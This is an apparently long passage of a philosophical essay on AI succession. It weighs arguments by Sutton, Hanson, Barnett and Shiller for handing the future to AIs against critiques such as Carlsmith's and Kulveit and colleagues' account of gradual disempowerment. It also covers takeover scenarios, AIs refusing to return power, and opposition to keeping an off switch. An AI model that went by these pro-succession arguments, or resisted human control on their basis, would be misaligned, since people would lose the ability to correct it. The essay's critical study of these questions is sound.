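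Sutton's version of premise 4, that no parent would want an off button for a child, concerns control, not death. In the essay excerpted by Slashdot, he complained that people discussing AI take for granted that we should be able to control it.

He is right about parents, but such a button is horrifying partly because switching off a child would kill her, whereas an engineer can stop a program and restart it the next day. Parents do want to be able to stop a child temporarily, as they do when they carry a screaming toddler away from a road. They lose that power when the child grows up, but the police can still lock her up if she attacks someone at 30. An AI more powerful than any police force would be in a position that no grown-up child has ever been in.

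In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession, either to AIs or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. His reasons were that no government speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the resources and power. He warned against "entitlement", the thought that because we were here first, things should always go well for us. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants, because other people will want something different and there will be conflict. He thought it better to concentrate on our own lives and families, over which we have more control.

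This makes some sense as advice to private individuals. But Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, and if so, the people building AIs are influencing the future whether or not they feel entitled to. A developer who trains a powerful model without considering its values still affects what those values will be.

Patel accepted Sutton's comparison with children. He pointed out that the Nazis were humans too, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them. He thought parents would be overdoing it if they planned for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, but said most parents try to give their children sound values so that they will behave decently if they ever become powerful. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said we can still teach our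 children to be honest and to refuse requests to do harm. Sutton then conceded that we teach children general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary.

By the end, the two men were much closer in their views than the question about the button suggests. Sutton had also told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien. If so, the comparison with a child can persuade only people who have already chosen to see AIs as offspring.

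### Would the Greeks be glad?

Carlsmith examines premise 4 most carefully in his essay on whether people who worry about AI "other" it. He first reconstructs Hanson's argument that they do. Hanson argues that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. He holds that AIs are no worse than future humans on either count, so the extra fear is mere partiality towards our own group.

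Carlsmith doubts Hanson's claim that AIs are no worse on either count, but for the sake of argument he grants the part about future humans. Suppose that, even without AI, human values would drift so far that our descendants would care only about something like making paperclips, and that we would still find their world worthless after thinking it over as carefully as we could. Hanson takes this as a reason to worry less about AIs. Carlsmith replies that anyone who wants the future to be good should instead worry about future humans too, and try to influence what they come to value.

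Hanson answers this question by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Most of us are, but that is very weak evidence that the Greeks were right not to. Carlsmith points out that nearly any being is glad of the process that gave it its values, since a different process would have produced someone who wanted other things. If we accidentally filled the future with creatures whose only aim was to cause suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. The non-identity problem makes Hanson's test even easier to pass, because most changes to the past would have meant that we never existed.

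Carlsmith suggests asking instead, much as Mowshowitz did, whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. One traditional answer is that they would. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, but perhaps he would come to agree with us if we could go through the arguments with him. In that case, he would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had found a way to prevent anyone from ever abolishing slavery.

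But Hanson can't easily give this answer, since he thinks that argument seldom changes values and that the Greeks would be appalled by ours. This leaves him with a dilemma. If the Greeks would approve of us on reflection, then letting go turned out well for them, but that reassures us about AIs only if AI values will also change in ways that we would approve of on reflection. If the Greeks would be horrified even on reflection, then by their standards it turned out badly, and it is hard to see why we should follow their example. (Carlsmith himself suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified they would be.)

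I think Hanson's best reply is that premise 4 is about rights, not results. A devout father may be heartbroken when his adult daughter leaves his church, and may still believe after years of reflection that she has made a terrible mistake, but he has no right to stop her. In the same way, a generation might have good reason to regret what its successors will value but no right to prevent it. This avoids the dilemma because it doesn't depend on the father or the Greeks being pleased. The difficulty is that the daughter already exists and has views to override, while most of our successors don't exist yet.

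Choosing who will exist is different from altering someone who already exists. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. You push the boulder aside so that it hits another button and creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Hanson has accused people who want to control AI of favouring "genocide, slavery, lobotomy, or mind-control", but you have not tampered with anyone's mind here, since Sally never existed and Bill has had the same values from the start.

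The example is less helpful for AI as companies now make it. Carlsmith notes that present-day training is not much like creating a mind from scratch and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. Developers first train a network on huge amounts of text, then adjust its behavior at length. Nobody yet knows whether the network has interests of its own by the time this adjustment starts. If it does, developers may be doing something to Sally after all; if it doesn't, they are still only deciding whom to create.

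Choosing who will exist is not always innocent either. One of Hanson's readers imagined a worker who wanted nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. If such a person happened to be born, it might be cruel to stop them cleaning. It is much less clear that a company should design people like that, even if they were all happy and could not have existed otherwise.

Carlsmith admits he still feels some discomfort about controlling what future people value, and he thinks people working on AI should too. He asks who we are to divert the boulder, and whether doing so is "playing too much God". One good reason for the discomfort is that the person pushing the boulder may have bad values. Another is that a handful of people would be choosing for everybody, which would be troubling even if they chose well. These are reasons to share the decision widely and leave room for correction, but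 not to let the boulder roll on towards Sally.

### What parents already do

Much of the disagreement about premise 4 comes from using the word "control" for very different kinds of influence. The table separates four of them.

| Kind of influence | What parents do | What AI developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Educating: giving someone reasons and examples that they can question | Bring up a child for about eighteen years | Train models on explanations of why they should behave in certain ways |
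| Selecting: choosing which possible being will exist | Choose a partner or a donor, and sometimes screen embryos for disease | Choose training methods, and abandon models that turn out badly |
| Constraining: limiting what someone can do, whatever they want | Set rules and bedtimes until the child grows up | Monitor models, restrict what they can reach and keep the power to stop them |
| Altering: changing an existing mind without going through its judgement | Very little, apart from medical treatment | Retrain a model that already behaves as if it had preferences |

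Parents educate their children extensively, and this is widely accepted. They select which children to have only to a modest extent, usually for health and hardly ever for opinions. They constantly constrain small children but leave grown-up children mostly free. Most would refuse to alter a child's mind directly. In 1972, Jonas worried that schools might give pupils drugs to make them want to learn, which would bypass the pupils' own reasons for learning.

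If premise 4 means that no generation may influence what its successors value, every parent and every school violates it. A more plausible version would forbid us only from making our values permanent and from overriding the judgement of successors who can judge for themselves. I think most people would accept that version, with exceptions for a few basic rights. But it allows AI developers to teach AIs honesty, choose not to create dangerous minds and, for some time at least, keep an off switch.

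It is harder to say how long we should control what AIs value. We stop constraining children at about eighteen because we know from long experience what most adults are like, and because others can limit the damage any one adult does. Neither reason applies yet to AIs that could run the world. If a trustworthy AI had interests of its own, it would be unfair to keep it under control forever, but we could not tell from its age alone that it was trustworthy.

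### Lock-in and the case for AIs that change their minds

The more plausible version of premise 4 rules out lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes permanent. Until now, lock-in has been almost impossible, though many of our ancestors did all they could to keep control. They tied up estates so that no heir could sell them, and left land to the Church in perpetuity. They failed partly because they died and partly because children adopt only some of their parents' values. If the correlation between parents' and children's attitudes is about 0.3, and earlier generations influence children only through their parents, the correlation with great-grandchildren is 0.3³, or about 0.03. An AI government could copy its values exactly into every successor, and it need never grow old. Our generation may therefore soon be able to fix the values of later ones, which earlier generations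 wanted to do but couldn't.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should aim to pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons to. The fear of locking in today's mistakes is central to the argument. The blogger thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first society in history without some enormous moral blind spot. We may be wrong, for example, about the suffering of wild animals or the treatment of conscious digital minds, which could one day greatly outnumber humans. The blogger also argues that AIs could be wiser and kinder than we are, and could think faster in an emergency.

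By the essay's rough guesses, a future guided by a fair compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one guided by the correct view. A future guided by no moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1 per cent of the best. These figures assume that value keeps growing as happy minds spread through space. A reader who rejects that assumption can ignore the figures and still worry about blind spots.

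Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to AIs with generational turnover. Most people would oppose fixing today's values for ever, and are willing to leave the future to later generations who will disagree with them. Keeping values much the same over a long enough time would require a terrifying lock-in, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on everyone who came after them. Without a lock-in, values will drift anyway, so the prospect of AIs' values ending up far from ours is no special objection to AIs. Left to itself, drift favours whichever values spread best, so it would be better to have AIs that are guided by moral argument.

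This is a good argument against fixing everything, but it doesn't address fixing a few things and leaving the rest open. Bentham's Bulldog considers partial lock-in only as a division of territory, in which humans keep something like the solar system and reflective AIs decide what happens beyond it. Lock-in can also be limited by subject. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and leaves almost everything else to later majorities. Hardly anyone thinks this restricts later generations too much, and Jefferson's exception for the rights of man follows the same idea. A generation that made AIs respect the rights of living people, but let them revise their other values, would lock in far less than in the Egyptian case.

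The proposal also involves much more control over successors than it may first appear to. Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, have stable preferences, are extremely good at philosophy and are willing to revise their values. The AIs should also first prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. The proposal is therefore to choose our successors very carefully and then give up control over them, which anyone who accepts the strictest form of premise 4 would have to reject.

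Judging the tests would be difficult too. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting humans veto a superintelligent AI to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But we know that Carlsen's moves are better because he wins. If an AI told us after long reflection that we should use most of the Earth for something we found horrible, we would have no similar way to check whether it understood more than we did or had made a mistake. Aristotle would be in the same position if we told him about abolition, but he could at least argue with us as an equal. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral answers are harder to check than many others, and hopes that AIs can become good enough at philosophy for us to trust them.

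The strongest reason for caution is that we might not be able to take power back from AIs. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving humans in charge could be irreversible too, since humans have locked in bad institutions for very long periods. The historical point is fair, but handing over power is riskier, because AIs much cleverer than us could refuse to return it, whereas humans who keep power this year can still hand it over next year. The essay recommends that an early handover include a legal way for humans to regain control, similar to a constitutional convention.

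Jefferson had already considered a similar safeguard, the power of each new generation to repeal laws it dislikes, and argued that it was no substitute for having laws expire after 19 years. He wrote that bad laws survive even when most people oppose them, because the people cannot all assemble, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. By the same reasoning, any authority that humans give to AIs should expire after a fixed period unless humans vote to renew it. An expiry date would protect people better than a right of repeal, but only while the AIs were willing to respect it or humans could still enforce it.

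## Force, consent and speed in the handover

An expiry date on AIs' authority is useful only if we give them that authority deliberately, and they might acquire it in other ways. Premise 5 is that the handover can be as peaceful and willing as inheritance. The word "can" makes this easy to defend, since nearly anyone can imagine such a handover. It is harder to show that one is likely, or that a peaceful and lawful handover would also be willing.

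### What makes inheritance acceptable

When one human generation succeeds another, parents mostly choose to have their children, raise them and then live alongside them for decades. Nobody kills the old to make room, and they keep their savings and the protection of the law until they die. Power passes gradually, as one judge retires and a farmer leaves her fields to her son a few months later.

There are exceptions. Some children are unplanned, and people without children are succeeded by other people's children. Some heirs have murdered for an inheritance, but English courts generally refuse to let killers inherit from their victims. The table compares inheritance with three ways AIs might come to power.

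| Feature of inheritance | Violent takeover | Loss of power through markets and politics | Handover by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessors choose and raise their successors | A few companies do | Companies build them and customers adopt them | Voters choose among AIs that companies have built |
| The two overlap for decades | No | Probably | Yes, if the AIs keep to the terms |
| The old keep property and legal protection | No | On paper, at least | Yes, if the AIs keep to the terms |
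| Power passes gradually | No | Yes, though perhaps within a few years | Depends on the terms |
| Nobody dies to make room | No | Nobody kills them, but some may become destitute | Yes, if the AIs keep to the terms |

A violent takeover has almost nothing in common with inheritance, and if it killed everyone, people would lose some 350 to 400 billion years of life. The LessWrong post *unpicking extinction* argues that people who would murder us can hardly be worthy successors. The post applies this to superhuman people as well as to machines, so its objection is to the killing. But that rules out only the killers, who may not be the ones who enjoy the world afterwards. Those who come after them could be decent, as plenty of conquerors' descendants are.

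### Barnett's two kinds of disempowerment

Barnett, who wants AI to develop faster, agrees that the violent disempowerment of humans by AIs is morally bad. But he thinks peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, in which humans willingly transfer power to AIs through legal and economic processes, will probably be good, or at least neutral. He had already written in 2023 that "a peaceful AI takeover would be good", meaning one in which AIs obtain legal rights and people hire them to run society.

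He also expects the handover to be peaceful. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he began in 2020, he argued in April 2024 that probably no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. AIs whose goals differ from ours would instead campaign for legal rights, then trade their labour for property. Humans would benefit, because trade usually benefits both sides. He compares such AIs to genetically engineered people, who might be much cleverer than everyone else but would have little reason to overthrow the state. He is as willing to give AIs some control of the future as to give it to human children who do not share his exact values.

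Barnett uses mosquitoes to argue that a much stronger party may prefer trading with a weaker one to wiping it out, contrary to what many people who fear AI assume. If we could talk to mosquitoes, he says, we would happily supply them with stored blood in exchange for a promise never to bite us, since this would be cheaper than eradicating them. We don't trade with them because they can't make agreements, not because they are weak.

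Barnett's mosquito example refutes the general assumption, which is all he wanted from it. But the mosquitoes can offer only to stop biting, so if we invented a perfect repellent, we would stop sending them blood. Humans can currently offer AIs much more, including labour, land and the protection of human police. How long a bargain with them lasts depends on how long they need those things from us.

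Barnett's phrase "peaceful or voluntary" also joins two conditions, and a handover could meet one without the other. A tenant who leaves because her rent has doubled goes peacefully, but she has not chosen to move in the way that someone who retires to the seaside has. A whole society might likewise lose power to AI peacefully without having chosen to give it up.

### How people could lose power without a crime

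*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI breaking a law or even wanting power. (Kulveit is the researcher who objected to Bostrom's calculation.)

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and the systems cannot run without people. They think we underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need human work.

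Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and you have the money for it because somebody wants your work. Suppose AIs become better and cheaper than people at most jobs, including management. A firm that insists on human managers then loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for work they expect AIs to do, which makes it more likely that AIs will do it. As wages shrink, what people want has less effect on what the economy produces.

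Governments depend on people in much the same way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and police, and the soldiers and police may refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence has given rulers a reason to educate their people and share power with them. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by AI police would need its citizens even less than any oil state does.

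Culture would lose a similar safeguard, because an idea as costly to its believers as the Shakers' ban on sex could spread without them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct the others would shift the problem from one system to another. If the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people would have enough to eat, but the government would control their income, and they would no longer control the government's. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to win rules that let them replace more people.

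The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are at least as rich as before but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Both could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

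### The farmland question

A forum user asked Barnett about a small version of this problem, in which AIs legally buy up farmland and use it for something else until large numbers of people can no longer feed themselves. Barnett answered that this would be bad whether AIs or humans did it, but that he does not expect it. He thinks automation will create so much wealth that people will live comfortably on dividends, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives or the sale of what they own. He also expects some to have jobs in which customers prefer a human, perhaps in childcare.

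The answer is reasonable for goods that factories can make in any quantity, but less so for land. Suppose people receive all the world's income today, and the economy then doubles every year for ten years, the pace Hanson thought we could adapt to. It would be 1,024 times as large. If human incomes had risen tenfold, people would be richer than at any time in history but would receive only about 1 per cent of the total. A field whose price had kept up with the economy would cost about a hundred times as many years of human income as it does now. People who owned fields would do very well as long as they kept them, while people who rented would struggle to pay for land.

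This has precedents. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of families because they could make more money from sheep than from tenants. Most of the evictions were legal, and some families watched as the roofs were taken off their houses. Britain was growing richer at the time, but this did little for the people evicted.

Owning property may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost their dominance to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues would predict this loss of power, but most of the aristocrats stayed comfortable, as Barnett would predict. It helped that the entrepreneurs ate the same food and wanted secure titles to land of their own.

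Suppose Barnett is right and everyone remains comfortable. Relative disempowerment would still differ from ordinary generational turnover, in which people lose influence in old age, usually after having had some. If AIs took over every important decision in 2040, people of every age would lose influence over those decisions, and a girl born in 2050 would never have any, however well she lived.

### Whether people would let it happen

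Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would gradually lose power without resisting. He complains that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* include every process that makes matters worse and hardly any that would improve them. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who hear that a bank may fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore set off mass movements and serious conflict before AIs can run anything.

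Jedlička's point is a good objection to the idea that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they mostly expect competition to defeat it. Still, the objection does little to help defend premise 5. If people resist, succession happens only if they lose, and in that case the handover was not willing and may not have been peaceful.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" for AI agents. It expects politics to protect people, because they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but they worry that politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, so that elections would decide less and less. Rights do sometimes outlast the needs that produced them. For example, 80-year-olds can still vote, although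 no government relies on them to fight its wars. But the young have a selfish reason to respect the old, since they expect to be old themselves, and AIs would lack that reason.

### Speed, and the property of obsolete humans

Hanson concedes that a single AI that improved itself very quickly and conquered everything would be less likely to preserve the property rights of "obsolete humans" than a whole world of minds changing together. If minds changed together, we could hope that older ones would be allowed to retire to the margins and live off their investments. He adds that even this is far from assured if culture changes as fast as he thinks it might.

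Humans' property may be safer under many AIs than under one. AIs that trade with each other would need courts and secure titles, and they might hesitate to rob humans in case they are next. A single AI that ran everything would have nobody to trade with and no use for property law. But property law protects only those it recognises as owners. Victorian businessmen had very secure property, but until 1882 most of what an English wife earned or inherited could legally pass to her husband unless a settlement or some narrower statute protected it.

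Hanson also argues that critics who fear AIs much more than fast-changing humans must believe that human descendants would be far less likely to kill earlier generations, and he asks how sure they are of that. Younger generations have mostly not killed older ones, but there are exceptions. In the summer of 1966, at the start of China's Cultural Revolution, students in Beijing beat some of their teachers to death. Their values had changed very quickly, with encouragement from the country's leaders. But most young people in China did not kill their elders, and the movement ended within about ten years.

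A "gradual" handover can also be much faster than generational change. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He thought this would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. These are one man's guesses, but on his timetable a woman who was 20 when the process began could be dead before she was 40. In ordinary turnover, she would spend those years gaining influence. A slower handover would also give people time to notice mistakes and several elections in which to correct them.

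### Whose consent would count

A defender of premise 5 could reply that nobody asks the old whether they agree to be replaced either, so AIs shouldn't need a permission that children don't. The best answer is that nobody decides that people will grow old and die. But if some people built AIs and put them in charge, they would be doing something to everyone else, and we usually expect people to ask first.

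Those carrying out a handover might seek the consent of a majority. Häggström wanted a solid majority in favour before anyone ran a much smaller risk. About 5.6 billion people are aged 20 or over, so a worldwide vote of 51 per cent would still override 2.7 billion of them. The losers of an ordinary vote can usually try again at the next election, but after a permanent handover there might not be another election that mattered. A vote in one country would be worse, since a few hundred million people could decide for the other eight billion. And if AIs had the vote and could copy themselves, they could quickly create a majority.

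A rule requiring everyone's agreement would protect each person completely, but it would also rule out any handover, however good. Even if only one adult in a million refused, there would be about 5,600 refusals, and children could not give valid consent. A weaker rule would let those who refused keep their own territory and government. That would respect them only if the AIs could be relied on to leave the territory alone.

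Every constitution binds people who couldn't agree to it because they weren't born yet. We accept this largely because they can amend it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. People delegate decisions all the time, but they keep ways to change the rules and take the authority back. Surviving humans would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost meaningful influence and had no realistic means of restoring it. A generation could therefore delegate a great deal to AIs without wronging the next, provided the next could undo it.

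Barnett thinks most people care much less about distant descendants than about people now alive. He may be right, since people save little for posterity and have fewer children than they used to. But how much people care about their descendants affects how they would vote more than what they are entitled to vote for. For example, the law rightly stops parents from spending their children's trust fund, even though many would like to.

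### What the polls say about consent

None of the recent polls discussed here includes a question on whether Americans would accept AIs as successors. The closest question is probably one in a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with little difference between the parties. She also reports that 64 per cent think AI is developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.

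Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (wording from Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). A parent can be very concerned about kidnapping while thinking it very unlikely, so the answers do not show how probable people think extinction is. They also do not measure views on a handover that everyone survives.

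The same Quinnipiac poll found that 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Presumably, most people who distrust those leaders don't want them to choose humanity's successors. But a few might prefer an honest AI to a dishonest executive, and there is no way to identify them from these questions.

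Roser warns that wording affects the results, and that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. He leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 said they thought the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent in a properly sampled survey. In all five surveys he compares, more Americans are negative than positive about AI.

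People can view AI negatively without refusing it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them only to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations first and AI companies fourth when asked who should decide about its development. Most expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway, but expecting it does not give companies permission to build it.

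Barnett's peaceful route starts with legal rights for AIs. Anthis and Ladak (2024) report that in 2023, 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. But 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, so some respondents must have supported both. They might be willing to protect sentient AIs without wanting to be governed by them.

Given these results, nobody can claim that Americans have already agreed to AI succession, but the results don't show that Americans would always refuse. Attitudes might soften after ten years of good experience with AI, or harden after one disaster. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people whose agreement would matter.

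### Whether humanity could choose its own replacement

If 90 per cent of the world's adults voted to hand control to AIs permanently, the vote could usefully be compared to a will, since premise 5 is about inheritance. A will is valid only if the person making it understands what she is giving away and nobody has coerced her. She can change it until she dies or loses the capacity to. Courts closely scrutinise a will that a nurse has drafted in her own favour, even if she cared for the patient well.

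A vote on AI succession might fail all these tests. Few voters would understand what a world run by AIs would be like, because nobody has lived in one. Many would ask an AI how to vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, argues that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, but becomes one if it distorts what people believe or gives them values that aren't really their own. The AIs, or the companies behind them, would also benefit most. And unlike someone making a will, the voters would still be alive after giving everything away, and might not be able to reverse the decision.

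Better information and independent advice could help with the first two problems, but permanence is harder to fix. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. Not everyone agrees, and monks and soldiers do sign away much of their liberty. But a monk can leave the monastery, a soldier's term ends, and both commit only themselves, while a permanent handover to AI would also bind later generations.

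In 1660 the Danish estates, under some pressure, made their monarchy hereditary and let the king settle the constitution. He made himself absolute, and Danes lived under absolute rule until 1848, when a large crowd marched to the palace in Copenhagen and the king gave way. The estates had no right to bind later generations for 188 years, but those generations could still get their power back because the king needed Danish soldiers and taxpayers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an AI government would not need human soldiers or taxpayers.

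People could bring about succession without any vote. If everyone freely decided not to have children, each would be deciding only about their own life, and there would be no minority to override. Jefferson's argument that the living can't give the earth away for ever would not apply, because it rests on the claims of later generations, and there would be none. The last generation could then leave the world to AIs without taking it from anyone. But the choice would have to be unanimous, because if even one couple had a child, that child would have a claim on the world that nobody else was entitled to give away.

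## Whether good successor lives make up for the loss

Even if the last human generation could leave the world to AIs without robbing anyone, the kind of lives the AIs went on to have would still matter. Premise 6 is that the successors' lives would be worth as much as human lives. Many defenders of succession expect them to be better and hope this will make up for the human lives that end or never begin. Philosophers have mostly worked out their views on this kind of compensation by thinking about farm animals.

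### From pigs to people

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended meat-eating by saying that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". If nobody ate bacon, farmers would breed hardly any pigs. In *Taking Life*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument. It holds that creating another animal can make up for killing one, if the new animal's life is at least as pleasant as the rest of the first one's would have been.

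Singer thinks that anyone who holds the total view must accept this in principle. On that view only the sum of well-being matters, so animals are like jars that hold something valuable. If a jar breaks, nothing is lost as long as the contents go into another one. (Singer warns against taking the image too literally, because pleasure can't exist outside a conscious being.)

The same reasoning applies to beings other than pigs, and to any number of them. Singer points out that if it is good to have as many happy beings as the planet can hold, we should get rid of almost all humans to make room for a far larger number of small, happy animals. If we substitute AIs for the small animals, this becomes an argument for AI succession.

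Singer tried to exempt people on the grounds that a being that sees itself as existing over time usually wants to go on living, and killing it thwarts that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, then new preferences created to replace that desire should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a desire in order to satisfy it does no good in itself. For example, we give thirsty people water, but we don't make people thirsty so that we can give it to them. On this account, a new desire counts as a negative until it is satisfied, and satisfying it only cancels that negative.

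But everyone has some desires that are never satisfied, so every life would be bad overall and it would be better if nobody were born. Singer avoided this conclusion by adding a second kind of value, such as that of love or knowledge, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. Jeff McMahan argues in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally “Replaceable”?* (2025) that this addition makes people replaceable again. If the second kind of value can outweigh the unsatisfied desires in a new life, then enough new lives can outweigh one living person's desire to go on. If it can never outweigh them, having children is wrong. Singer had already conceded part of this in a reply to critics published by the National Humanities Center (2011), accepting that his view does not rule out killing one being to replace it with a much better-off one.

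McMahan concludes that any utilitarian theory that counts the good of possible new people must allow living people to be replaced if there are enough new people. He relies instead on moral limits on killing, which apply even when killing would produce more good. He does not think these limits are absolute and allows that extreme conditions might override them, though he expects that this will never happen in practice. A defender of succession could argue that a galaxy full of happy AIs would be an extreme condition.

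### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The best-known philosophical argument for replacing humanity does without killing altogether. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues roughly as follows.

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including being conscious.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
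3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Human lives fall well short of the best possible, and the land and energy they use could support better artificial lives.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.

Therefore, once we can build such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave them our resources.

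Shiller takes the first two steps for granted and argues for the third. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by overheating the planet, even though the people who would suffer from it would not otherwise have existed. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we have a reason to make the future better. When our choice determines who will exist, it does not raise or lower any particular person's well-being. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, so avoiding harm is the same as doing good, even if lowering people's well-being ordinarily seems worse than failing to raise it. He adds that nearly every policy with long-lasting effects does some harm, so we could hardly adopt any of them if future benefits did not count.

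Shiller rules out force and suicide, and would let anyone who wants children have them. He imagines that each generation would be smaller than the last, with artificial offspring to keep the final humans company. He calls this the "good and decent thing" to do, but does not say it is a duty.

He also grants that some of our imperfections may make life better, but says we would be remarkably lucky to have exactly the right amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that the children will value solvency more later. If a good life needs obstacles, we could design artificial creatures to face the most worthwhile ones. He argues against improving humans instead, saying that our bodies are hard to fix and need a lot of food and space.

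Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we could keep a few small human communities if diversity required it. With the second reply he concedes a good deal, because humanity would then not be extinct and the dispute would be about how much of the Earth it should keep.

Shiller's argument partly escapes a criticism that McMahan makes of Singer. Singer supports replaceability with cases where someone chooses which of two possible children to have. McMahan replies that the same number of people ever exist whichever child is chosen, whereas killing and replacing someone creates an extra person. Suppose you could either save a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, or create a new person who would live to 60. Both options provide 60 years of life, but few people would think the reasons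 for them equally strong. Shiller is mostly asking whether the next generation should be human or artificial, which is more like choosing between two possible children. But if he also favours AIs because the same resources could support more of them, he is relying on the value of extra lives, which McMahan thinks gives us a weaker reason than the interests of existing people.

Shiller's assumptions are more doubtful than his moral argument. He imagines designers who give artificial creatures whatever would make those creatures' lives go best, but companies now design AIs to be useful to customers. A mind built to answer questions may have a wonderful life, a dreadful one or none at all. Shiller accepts that sceptics can read his paper as a reason to reject one of his assumptions, and he finds it very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious. But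 he warns that this doubt leaves the moral question open, since we may understand minds better one day.

### Asteroids and AIs

Barnett's argument starts from a violent takeover, which Shiller's proposal excludes. He is replying to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, there would be room for 10²³ people at a time. If the stars instead powered computers that simulated human minds, there would be room for about 10³⁸.

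Every century of delay in settling these stars therefore wastes an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless argued that people who want to maximise total well-being should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste at most 1 per cent of the available time, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

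Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that this reasoning applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AIs that killed everyone would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the stars. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but AIs could still live the 10²³ later lives.

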